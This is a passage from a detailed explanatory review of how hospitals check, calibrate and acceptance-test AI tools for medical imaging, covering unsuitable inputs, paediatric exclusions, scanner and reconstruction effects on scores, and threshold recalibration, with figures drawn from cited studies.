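Protocol names are a poor guide to a patient's age. *Radiation dose of computed tomography in pediatric head trauma imaging* reports that 17.7% of 96 injured children did not get an age-appropriate protocol, possibly because of time pressure and the difficulty of judging a child's age or size in an emergency. A rule that excluded children from an adult tool by looking for "child" in the protocol name could have missed those patients, so it is safer to calculate age from the date of birth.

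Software can repair some headers. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* tested a commercial product that combines rules with image analysis. The product identified the type of scan correctly every time, but it labeled the body part correctly in only 36 of 41 head CTs and left it blank in 6 of 73 CTs of the facial bones. A hospital that routes scans by repaired labels still needs a plan for wrong and missing ones.

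### Examinations that get no result

Commercial AI tools also fail on some examinations that reach them. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports that a brain-haemorrhage detector failed to complete three of 435 consecutive head CTs (0.7%). *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, gives technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for commercial haemorrhage tools. These figures are second-hand, and the original studies may have defined failure differently. At the meta-analysis's rates, a hospital that performs 10,000 head CTs a year would have between 190 and 520 without an AI result.

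The 15% failure rate of the heart-artery models in Montreal is much higher, but mostly because of errors in selecting examinations, a step that a study can do by hand beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways* notes that the study of one commercial head CT tool excluded post-operative scans, children under seven and examinations with missing series in advance, and gave no rate of unreadable scans. A buyer should ask which examinations a vendor excluded before calculating its failure rate.

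None of these rates includes examinations that the router never sent, which show up only in a comparison with the PACS.

### A child's head CT

A missing result is most dangerous when staff believe the software has checked the examination. The Royal College of Radiologists illustrates this with a case it presents as hypothetical, although the same appendix calls it "an anonymised clinical example". The case should not count as a documented incident.

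In the case, a general hospital uses an AI triage tool that moves abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan during a busy shift. The tool is not approved for children and does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming the tool will flag it. Adults' and children's scans share one list, so it is hard to see that this one is a child's. The radiologist reaches the child's scan several hours later.

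The fictional department keeps using the tool for adults and changes its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list. Other patients wait slightly longer, but the change does not depend on anyone remembering the tool's limits. The college also recommends that radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist. Direct reporting would have prevented the delay even if the software had been approved for children and had missed the bleeding.

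In 2022, the American College of Radiology (ACR) issued a warning in a memorandum titled *Triage Algorithms for Medical Imaging Pose a Safety Risk to Children*. According to the Royal College, it concerned an AI tool that failed to detect a haemorrhage in a child. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes the 2022 warning more generally, as a concern that triage tools trained on adults move important findings in children down the list and delay their care. Neither account makes clear whether the software missed the bleeding when it analysed the child's scan or never analysed the scan at all, and the two failures would need different remedies.

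Sammer (2022) wrote in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* that in "at least a couple instances" staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the AI had found nothing, when it had not run on children at all. Sammer, who chaired the ACR's working group on AI for children, called these reports anecdotes, and they do not show how often this mistake happens.

Even if the error is rare, most children's CTs in the United States took place in hospitals that also scan adults and may use adult AI tools. Just over a quarter took place at children's hospitals, according to ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022). The ACR working group advises hospitals that scan both groups to check whether children wait longer once a tool starts to prioritise adults.

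*Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* warns that hospitals could accidentally run the adult tool on children and that the results could falsely alarm or reassure staff. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* provides experimental evidence of false alarms. Researchers trained models on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. Below the age of 11, the younger the child, the more often the models raised a false alarm. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not solve the problem.

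An adult tool may work well on some children. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of an adult haemorrhage tool on 1,996 head CTs of children aged six and over. The tool detected 94.2% of haemorrhages and left 94.7% of the other scans unflagged, and 62.5% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that there were about 170 haemorrhages and that the tool missed about ten. Sammer, a co-author of the test, said that no triage tools for children were yet available. A hospital that excludes older children may therefore be denying them a useful tool, though the test did not include children under six.

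### Checking an input before the software uses it

An input check automatically tests, before anyone sees the software's result, whether the software has been evaluated on that kind of examination. The main methods use different information and miss different problems.

| Method | What it examines | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header rule | Header fields | Wrong scanner, age or slice thickness | Any image with a wrong label |
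| Image classifier | Pixels | Wrong body part, view or orientation | Defects absent from its own training |
| Statistical test | Distance from the evaluated images | Differences that nobody anticipated | Bad inputs that look ordinary |
| Refusal by the model | Uncertainty of the model's own answer | Borderline cases | Confident mistakes |

Header rules are inexpensive, fast and easy to explain, so they should come first. An image classifier, a second model that recognises what an image shows, can then catch examinations with wrong labels. *Standardizing DICOM annotation* searched 20,000 images for pictures of the breast and required the header and the classifier to agree, so that a mistake by one alone could not let a wrong image in. This combined check found 165 images, all of them correct, and missed 1.3% of the breast images.

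A statistical test compares a new image with those used in the evaluation. In the simplest form, it takes one measured feature, x, and calculates

z = |x − m| / s,

where m is the average of that feature in the evaluated images and s is its standard deviation. If average brightness was 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 145 gets a z of 4.5, and a check that refuses everything above 3 would stop it. Practical tests combine many features. Mayo applies a related idea to header values, with alerts for new scanner models and for numbers outside the range seen before.

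However, a model can still read an unfamiliar image correctly. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* tested a tool whose developers had excluded post-operative scans and scans with severe artefacts from its training. The tool's performance did not fall when the test included such scans. A strict statistical check might have refused them all for no benefit.

A model can also decline to answer when its result is uncertain. *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* tested a head CT model with this option on 1,000 scans. The model gave no prediction for 168, called 103 urgent and called 729 non-urgent. Of those 729, 41 showed acute bleeding. The model therefore missed a third of the 124 haemorrhages in the scans it classified, so declining to answer on uncertain scans did not make its other answers safe.

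People can check inputs too. During UCSF's hip-fracture trial, a staff member spent about a minute checking each X-ray for quality and relevance before any doctor saw the software's result. That is easy for five examinations a day, but Mayo's algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Spending a minute on each run would take 167 hours a week, the work of at least four full-time staff.

Whichever method refuses an examination, staff have to see that it was refused and why, as users of the Montreal platform do. The radiographer in the Royal College's case would have known to call someone if the screen had shown "Not analysed: patient under 18".

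### A pilot with lumbar CT

Ye and colleagues tested a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that accepts both pictures and text, as an input check for their bone-density software. The model used each series' header data and a grid of nine sample slices to send the series on, hold it for a person to review, or exclude it. Because some scans appear upside down, the model also assessed the grid rotated by 180 degrees. It sent the series on if either version seemed to show enough of the lower spine.

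One physician labelled the 80 abdominal CTs. He judged that 65 covered enough of the spine and 10 did not, and the team left out 5 uncertain ones. The vision-language check accepted none of the 10 unsuitable scans and refused 2 of the 65 suitable ones. A basic check that the files were complete accepted all 10 unsuitable scans, because nothing was wrong with the files. The team also tried cropping each scan around the centre of the body without checking its suitability. The software then produced a bone-density value for 8 of the 10 unsuitable scans, and for 9 when the team also corrected the orientation.

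This evidence is promising but thin. With only 10 unsuitable scans, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 28%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The physician was not blinded, and the team had used the same 80 scans to develop its handling of orientation. His labels also covered only anatomy, so a scan with metal implants or a fracture could count as suitable.

Even when the system accepted a suitable scan, it did not always produce a usable measurement. On 26 CTs from patients with spinal tumours, the full system produced 21 values. The physician could not properly review 2 of them and found another questionable. When the team applied its spine-centred cropping to all 80 abdominal scans, the crop probably targeted the wrong tissue or missed the vertebra in 3.

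The pilot also shows why the share of examinations with a result is a bad measure of quality. Cropping with corrected orientation produced values for 78 of the 80 abdominal scans, while an earlier version of the system with the vision-language check produced values for 43. A buyer who compared only these totals would choose the cropping method, even though it measured nine scans that did not show enough of the spine.

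### Refusing too much or accepting too much

Most input checks have an adjustable limit, such as the z of 3 above. A stricter limit refuses more of the unsuitable examinations but also more of the suitable ones. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 head CTs a year, 400 of them unsuitable for its haemorrhage triage tool, and can choose between two limits.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
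| Share of suitable scans refused | 1% | 10% |
| Suitable scans refused | 96 of 9,600 | 960 of 9,600 |
| Share of unsuitable scans accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Unsuitable scans accepted | 120 of 400 | 20 of 400 |

Each year, the strict setting prevents 100 wrong acceptances but causes 864 more needless refusals. It is the better choice only if one wrong acceptance does more harm than 8.64 needless refusals.

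The better setting depends on what happens to a refused scan. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a refusal only means that the patient loses a place in the fast queue. If 10% of the 864 patients have a haemorrhage, about 86 patients with a haemorrhage lose their priority each year. That is a lot of harm to accept to avoid 100 unreliable results that a radiologist would check within hours, so the loose setting may be better, provided that staff do not treat an unflagged scan as normal. If the hospital instead lets software file normal examinations without a human reader, wrongly accepting a scan can mean that nobody ever sees the disease. The strict setting is then clearly better, and the hospital has to find a radiologist for the 964 additional scans the software refuses each year (864 suitable and 100 unsuitable), or about 19 a week.

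## How scanners and image processing change the software's results

An examination can get a different score when it is done on another scanner, even if the patient, body part and series are all correct. The equipment changes the pixels, which changes the score, but the threshold stays where the vendor or the hospital set it. A new threshold sometimes corrects the results. On some equipment, however, the software is worse at telling diseased patients from healthy ones, and a new threshold can't fix that. The hospital then has to change the images, change the software or avoid using the software on images from that equipment.

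### How a setting changes a score

| Source of difference | What it changes in the image | Why the score may change |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Pixel size, sharpness | A small calcification covers more or fewer pixels |
| Radiation dose | Grain | Faint lesions disappear in the grain |
| Reconstruction kernel | Sharpness and grain | Edges become steeper or softer |
| Slice thickness | How much tissue each pixel averages | Small lesions blend into their surroundings |
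| Manufacturer's processing | Contrast, edges, noise | The same tissue has a different texture and brightness |

X-ray photons reach the detector at random, so even perfect equipment produces some grain. Grain relative to the signal is proportional to 1/√dose, so a 50% higher dose reduces it by about 18%.

Slice thickness matters because each CT pixel gives the average density of a small block of tissue. If a nodule of 100 HU fills half the block and lung of −900 HU fills the rest, the pixel reads −400 HU. Software that counts only pixels above −200 HU as nodule will leave that pixel out. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* found that thicker slices made volume measurements less accurate for every type of nodule tested.

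The kernel, or reconstruction filter, can change a score even when the anatomy and the dose stay the same. Take a row of four pixels across the edge of a nodule. A smooth kernel might give 100, 113, 127, 140, and a sharp one 100, 92, 148, 140. The largest step between neighbours, d, is 14 in the first row and 56 in the second. Suppose a very simple model calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.1d − 4)).

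The smooth image scores 0.07 and the sharp one 0.83. With a threshold of 0.50, the software flags only the sharp image, although both show the same nodule. A real network combines millions of such calculations, so it is hard to predict from the settings alone whether its scores will rise or fall.

Manufacturers of mammography machines process the raw picture to suit the human eye, and AI companies mostly train on the processed version because hospitals rarely keep the raw one. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers header data from 498 machines in the United Kingdom. There were seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. The 43 machines of one Siemens model had ten different processing versions or settings between them. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose, and one screening centre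 used processing that no other centre did.

The audit did not measure AI scores, and many of these differences may be harmless. But small differences can matter. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a processing upgrade that made a hardly visible difference to the images, after which an AI tool recalled about four times as many women.

### Shifted scores and lost discrimination

At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of diseased examinations that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy ones that it leaves unflagged. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased examination scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

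The invented scores below are for three mammography devices, each used to image four healthy women and three with cancer. The vendor set the threshold at 30, using device A.

| Device | Healthy | Cancer | AUC | Cancers flagged at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 40, 60, 80 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 16, 24, 32 | 1.00 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 2, 6, 14, 22 | 5, 16, 32 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 |

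At the vendor's threshold, the software performs equally badly on devices B and C. On device B, every score is 40% of its value on device A, so the scores stay in the same order, and a threshold of 12 finds all three cancers with no false alarms. On device C, the scores of healthy and diseased women overlap. To find the third cancer there, the hospital has to lower the threshold to 5, which also flags three of the four healthy women. Recalibration (adjusting the threshold or rescaling the scores) can correct the results on device B, but on device C it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

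Both patterns occur with real scanners. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a research model to detect breast cancer, set its threshold on images from a Hologic device and then ran it on three other makes. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms moved. They summarised performance with the Youden index:

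J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On an IMS Giotto device in Hungary, it was only 0.295 at the original threshold. After the team realigned the scores, J rose to 0.651, about the same as on the other makes, so the model could already separate the cancers before the realignment.

*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reports the second pattern. It tested a research model that sorted mammograms into dense and non-dense breasts. Trained on Hologic images, the model reached an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. Five further models trained on separate sets of Hologic images all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images, so chance in the choice of training data does not explain the drop. Changing the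 threshold cannot fix an AUC of 0.56, which is close to random guessing.

The model trained on images from all three makes of scanner had the best overall results, though it also did worse on GE images. Each model was trained on images from about 2,200 women, far fewer than a commercial product would use, and assessed density, not cancer. The drop in performance may therefore be larger or smaller in products on the market.

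### Three mammography devices in Switzerland

The most detailed comparison of devices for a commercial product comes from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms taken at six sites in 2022 and 2023. The software scores each examination from 0 to 100. Screening had found 115 of the women's 130 cancers, and the other 15 were found within a year of a normal result.

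The scores depended strongly on the device. The median was 10 on the Siemens device, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. Among cancers found by screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28. Each site used one device at a time, so differences between sites' patients could have contributed to the gap. But after the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier surgery and first-time screening, the mean score was still 6.4 on Philips, compared with 16.6 on Siemens and 15.8 on GE.

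Blum and colleagues then set the threshold at the score with the highest Youden index, first for all examinations together and then for each device.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
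| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| **Device threshold** | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% | 87.7% |

At the common threshold, the software flagged almost one in four Siemens examinations and one in twenty Philips examinations. It missed 12 of the 35 cancers in the Philips examinations. A manager who looked only at the programme's overall sensitivity of 83.8% would not have seen the difference between the devices.

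With device-specific thresholds, the software flagged about 1,340 fewer women overall and found 111 cancers instead of 109. On the Philips device, it found four more cancers but flagged about 200 more women. The higher threshold on the Siemens device removed about 1,250 flags, but the software found two fewer cancers, so sensitivity fell.

The Siemens result follows from using the Youden index, which gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity. In this programme, a point of specificity corresponded to about 225 healthy women and a point of sensitivity to 1.3 cancers. A programme may accept that trade-off, but it should do so explicitly. It could instead set the sensitivity it requires and accept however many flags result.

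Even with a threshold set for the Philips device, the software missed 8 of 35 cancers on its images, a sensitivity of 77.1%. Lowering the threshold further would soon become impractical, because about a third of all Philips examinations scored 5 or more. Radiologists had found 33 of the same 35 cancers, which suggests that most of the tumours were visible on the images. However, the comparison favours the radiologists, because a cancer they missed was counted only if it appeared within a year.

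The Philips device therefore seems to shift the software's scores and also make the software somewhat worse at distinguishing examinations with cancer from those without. Changing the threshold can correct only the shift. The evidence for the shift is much stronger because it comes from thousands of examinations. The sensitivity of 77.1% is based on 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval (59.9% to 89.6%) overlaps the interval for Siemens.

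The device thresholds probably look somewhat better than they would in use, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same examinations. There were too few cancers for a separate test. They also simulated the AI as the only reader, whereas the product is meant to assist a radiologist, so the missed cancers don't predict what would happen in practice. Still, a radiologist who reads images from all three devices could find a score of 28 reassuring, even though it was the median for cancers found at screening on Philips images.

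The cause of the difference in scores is uncertain. An iCAD executive told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. Blum and colleagues suspect too little training on Philips images, but they also mention image processing, positioning and other technical factors. The product's licence covered every mammography device. Neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed.

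Leaving out the Philips device is a realistic option. On the other two devices, the simulated AI found 4.91 cancers per 1,000 examinations at the common threshold, compared with 4.85 for the usual reading by two radiologists. A single threshold is also easier to run and explain. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes could move towards the same device at all sites.

### Studies that found little difference

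Not every product varies this much. In *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) tested a version of Transpara, another breast cancer product, on 17,777 examinations from one European institution. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens devices and 0.92 on Hologic devices, so they concluded that Transpara's accuracy did not depend on the device's manufacturer.

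The same paper's results at a fixed threshold look less consistent across vendors, with sensitivity of 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic. The Hologic group had 33 cancers, so the gap amounts to about three cancers and could be chance. But the median scores also differed, by more than chance would easily explain. A buyer told that a product is "robust across vendors" should ask whether the claim refers to the AUC or to results at the threshold the hospital will use.

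*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) offers stronger evidence for consistent performance. It tested Kheiron's product Mia on 275,900 examinations from four makes of device. Across the three makes used in the United Kingdom, Mia's standalone sensitivity ranged only from 76.9% to 79.9% and its specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. Both figures were higher in Hungary, where all the images came from IMS Giotto devices. The paper attributes this to regional differences, but the effects of device and country cannot be separated there.

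Many of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron, but an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis. The thresholds also came from patients other than those tested, which avoids the flaw in the Swiss device thresholds. The study shows that one product can perform steadily across several makes, but it gives little evidence about other products, or about devices outside those four.

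### Recalibrating without knowing who has cancer

Choosing a threshold by the Youden index requires confirmed diagnoses, which a screening programme may not have for years. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked for Kheiron, developed a method that needs only scores:

1. Collect the software's scores on a reference device where its performance is known.
2. Collect its scores on the new device.
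3. Replace each new score with the reference score at the same percentile.

Scores from a new device can be converted to a reference device's scale by matching percentiles. If a score of 16 is at the 95th percentile on the new device and a score of 40 is at the 95th percentile on the reference device, 16 is converted to 40. In one study's mammography data, 250 examinations from the new device were enough for good results. *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies* (Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to breast density by matching percentiles between vendors' devices. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* warns that applying one threshold to raw AI outputs from several manufacturers could produce inconsistent results.

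Percentile matching keeps the order of the scores, so it cannot raise the AUC. It also assumes that disease is about equally common among the people scanned on each device. If the software flags 10% of healthy volunteers scanned on the reference device, percentile matching will make it flag 10% of the patients scanned on the new device. If 30% of those patients have cancer, the software must miss at least two-thirds of the cancers.

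*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) measured this effect on pathology slide scanners, with software that identifies dividing cells. It scored the software by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. At the natural frequency of dividing cells on the new scanner, percentile matching raised one model's F1 from 0.725 with the old threshold to 0.760. When the researchers resampled the cells so that 20% were dividing, matching lowered F1 from 0.609 to 0.566. At 60%, it lowered F1 slightly, from 0.784 to 0.771.

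A difference in score distributions between two devices is a useful warning, but a hospital cannot tell from the scores alone whether the equipment or the patients caused it. The hospital should therefore compare the patients scanned on each device before matching the devices' scores.

### Exposure settings in mammography

Settings can also affect the software and radiologists differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including X-ray exposure, compression force and machine version, in 28,278 screening examinations. The AI was a combination of 11 models from a public competition. Its specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in exposure, which means 45 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Exposure had no clear effect on the radiologists' specificity.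 Stronger compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no clear effect on the AI.

Radiologists cannot tell from their own experience which images the software will handle poorly. The study was observational, and exposure is higher partly because some breasts are thicker or denser, although the researchers adjusted for several clinical factors. The competition models were also weaker than the radiologists overall. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* gives a specificity of 76.9% for the AI and 88.7% for the radiologists, with similar sensitivity.

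Using a test object avoids the problem of differing patients. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) repeatedly X-rayed an artificial breast containing a suspicious mass and analysed the images with a newer version of Transpara. The software gave low scores at very low exposures, and in some of those images it did not mark the mass. The scores levelled off as the dose rose.

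Even when nothing was changed between exposures, five images of an artificial breast at ordinary clinical settings got scores between 33 and 56 on a scale of 1 to 100. Because of this random variation, a hospital cannot compare two devices by taking one image on each and needs the distribution of scores over many examinations. Scores for real patients may vary less, because the product normally combines four views and the artificial breast provided only one.

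### Kernels and lung nodules

The effect of image processing is easier to isolate in CT, because a computer can reconstruct the same raw data twice. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, tested a commercial product on scans of 300 people in a Chinese screening trial. The software had to identify scans with a nodule that would determine the patient's follow-up, meaning a solid or partly solid, non-calcified nodule of at least 30 cubic millimetres. Two radiologists had identified 111 such scans.

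The software recognised 86 of the 111 (77.5%) with a medium-soft kernel but only 35 (31.5%) with a sharp kernel, although the patients, scanner and dose were the same.

With the sharp kernel, the software still found most nodules but often misclassified them. It marked 97 of the 111 nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 91 with the sharp one, a difference that could be chance. When the software's largest nodule was also the one the radiologists had chosen, the software and the radiologists agreed on its type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel but in only 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In one published example, the software labelled a solid nodule as calcified, which removed it from the group that determines follow-up. A hospital that checks only whether the software marks each nodule would miss this fault.

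Slice thickness mattered much less. Sensitivity was 77.5% with 1 mm slices and 74.8% with 2 mm slices, although the team produced the thicker slices with software rather than on the scanner. The trial's radiologists used the medium-soft images to look for nodules and the sharp ones to measure them, so both series existed for every patient. At a hospital with a similar protocol, a routing rule that sends the software the wrong series would be enough to cause the failure.

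*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) also compared soft and sharp reconstructions, using scans from a large US screening trial. The preprint tests one openly available research model and no commercial product. Changing only the kernel altered the measured diameter of 155 nodules by an average of 0.27 mm. Although small, these changes moved 8 of the nodules (5.2%) across the 6 or 8 mm limits used in follow-up guidelines. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category, and none above 10 mm did. The changes went in both directions, so some patients would get too much follow-up and others too little.

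The kernel did not noticeably change the model's confidence that a nodule was present. When Soliman added simulated noise to another set of scans, however, confidence fell, mainly for nodules under 6 mm. The measured diameters stayed about the same, and the model still rarely missed a nodule entirely. The simulations do not correspond to any particular scanner, and the simulated kernel change shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real one. It is therefore unknown how much confidence would fall on a real low-dose scan.

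Mao and Soliman agree that the kernel affects how the software measures and classifies nodules more than whether it detects them. Their findings are not fully independent, because both detectors were trained on the same public collection of CT scans. Changing the detection threshold would not correct a wrong diameter or nodule type. The practical remedy is to send the software images reconstructed with the kernel its vendor used to evaluate it.

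### Whether the header reveals the difference

The router has to identify the right kernel in order to send it. A rule that reads the kernel field in the image header could separate the two patient kernels, because they have different names, B30f and B80f. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Soliman's argument that headers cannot reveal such differences and that software must measure them from the pixels.

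The identical labels come from scans of a phantom, an artificial test object. The header's kernel field contained "STANDARD" for images made with two different reconstruction methods, one traditional and one that reduces noise through repeated calculation. Images with the same kernel name can therefore differ. Soliman compared the pixels with this field only and did not test whether other header fields would have shown the difference.

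Mammography headers record how images were processed, but in a form that is hard to use. Mackenzie and colleagues found that each manufacturer stores this information in a different place, often in private fields. One Hologic field contained up to 145 values, and many entries are strings of letters and numbers with no key. A hospital may need the manufacturer's help to learn whether two machines process images the same way.

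Soliman's alternative uses four measurements from the pixels: noise, edge sharpness, the balance of fine and coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Together they separated soft from sharp patient images with an AUC of about 0.95. That is accurate enough to detect a change in a scanner's images as a group, but not to classify every scan correctly.

### When one AI tool feeds another

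Many scanners now use AI to calculate the image. A neural network removes noise or fills in missing data, which allows a lower dose or a faster scan. A second AI tool then analyses the image. The two tools often come from different companies, and a change in the first alters the input to the second.

*Impact of AIR™ Recon DL* compared AI-based and conventional image reconstruction on brain MRI scans of 74 healthy adults. Two neuroradiologists rated the AI-based images as better. But in those images, the measured volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, was about 4% larger on both sides. The study does not establish which measurement is more accurate.

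For a patient with repeat scans, the change in volume between scans matters more than the accuracy of each measurement. Suppose the hippocampus measures 3.80 mL on a conventional scan and then loses 4% of its volume, shrinking to 3.65 mL. If the hospital switches to AI-based reconstruction between scans, the new scan will show about 3.79 mL, and the patient's record will show almost no loss.

Some vendors supply both steps. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Volumetric Brain Analysis Correlated with CSF Biomarkers in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a United Imaging MRI system that uses AI to speed up the scan, after which the same group's software measures the brain. A single supplier can at least test the two together. However, the earlier validation the paper describes for the faster scan covers scan time, noise and contrast, and good results on those would not rule out a shift in measured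 volumes like the one in the hippocampus.

AI-based reconstruction can also help the second tool. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* found that, with a sharp lung kernel, AI-based reconstruction led to smaller errors in nodule volume than an older noise-reduction method did. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) placed artificial nodules in a chest phantom, scanned it on a Canon CT scanner at six dose settings and ran a Fujifilm nodule detector on the images. The table shows the share of nodules detected, counting only nodules of the sizes the product is designed to find.

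| Reconstruction method | Highest dose | Lowest dose |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 84.5% | 0% |
| Hybrid iterative | 83.3% | 71.4% |
| Model-based iterative | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| AI-based | 84.5% | 75.0% |

At the highest dose, which was still within normal limits for chest CT, the detector performed the same with AI-based reconstruction as with the traditional method. At the lowest dose, about one-seventieth of the highest, AI-based reconstruction kept the detector from failing, but the two iterative methods, which do not use AI, did nearly as well. The benefit came from removing noise, whatever the method. A phantom has none of the variety of real lungs, so these percentages are not estimates of rates in patients.

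The 0% result shows that a detector can fail on images that meet its instructions for use. The requirements that Tsuchiya and colleagues list for this detector cover image size, slice thickness, adult patients, scans without contrast dye and a lung kernel. They do not include a minimum dose or any reconstruction method beyond the kernel, so an input check based on them would have accepted the noisiest images. In at least one of those images, the detector failed at its first step, locating the lungs. It also produced almost no false marks at that setting, so its output looked like that of a healthy chest. Two radiologists who knew where the nodules were could still see 62.5% of them.

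## Testing the installed system before clinical use

A hospital could not have predicted from the vendor's documents that the Fujifilm detector would fail at the lowest dose. To find such failures, someone has to run the software on the hospital's own equipment and look at the results. In acceptance testing, a hospital tests the installed system against criteria that its staff set in advance.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines for medical physicists, *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), recommend that hospitals introduce AI as rigorously as they would a new CT or MRI scanner. The work can proceed in five stages. The criteria in the table are examples.

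| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Example of a pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection test | Lost, duplicate or misfiled results; unsuitable images that get through | Accuracy | Every test examination has the expected outcome |
| Retrospective test | Accuracy and flag rate on local images, for each scanner | Faults in live routing; changes since the images were taken | The software misses at most 12 of 49 known cancers |
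| Silent trial | Current flag rate, delays, missing results | How clinicians react; most missed disease | Flag rate within 2 points of the target |
| Limited release | Misunderstandings and extra work | Rare errors; how less willing users behave | Extra reading stays below an agreed limit |
| Full release | Problems at particular sites or on particular shifts | Disease that nobody has diagnosed yet | Each new site first passes its own connection test and silent trial |

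Staff who set the criteria after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever the software achieved. The American College of Radiology tells practices to agree on the measures of acceptable performance before the evaluation starts, and to fit them to the patients concerned. For children, the practice should state the age groups.

### Connection test

The connection test follows invented patients along the whole path from scanner to screen. Most of the examinations should be faulty on purpose, because good ones show only that the system works when nothing is wrong. For a lung-nodule detector that accepts adults only, the list might look like this:

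| Test examination | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult chest CT | One result, beside the right patient, within the agreed time |
| Vendor's benchmark scan | The score that the vendor obtained |
| Chest CT with no date of birth | Held back, with the reason on the worklist |
| Abdominal CT labelled as a chest | Refused |
| Chest CT with 20 slices missing | Refused |
| The same chest CT sent three times | One result |
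| Two patients with the same name, sent together | Each result beside its own patient |
| Ordinary chest CT while the AI server is off | "Not analysed" on the worklist |

Every exclusion in the instructions for use needs at least one test examination. Google's mammography software, for instance, excludes images smaller than 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, examinations with missing or additional views, and women with breast implants. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress-testing the software with severe metal artefacts and with anatomy unlike the training images, and recording the results before the software can influence care.

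The model files also need checking. Before release, Kadoury and colleagues audited every model on their platform and found several faulty ones, none of which had reached clinicians. Some heart-ultrasound models lacked a component needed to sort the views, other models had no trained weights, and one was labeled with the wrong type of scan.

The system should fail the connection test if even one outcome is unexpected, since a router that misfiles one result in eight will misfile more. But a perfect score does not show whether the software recognises disease.

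### Retrospective test on local images

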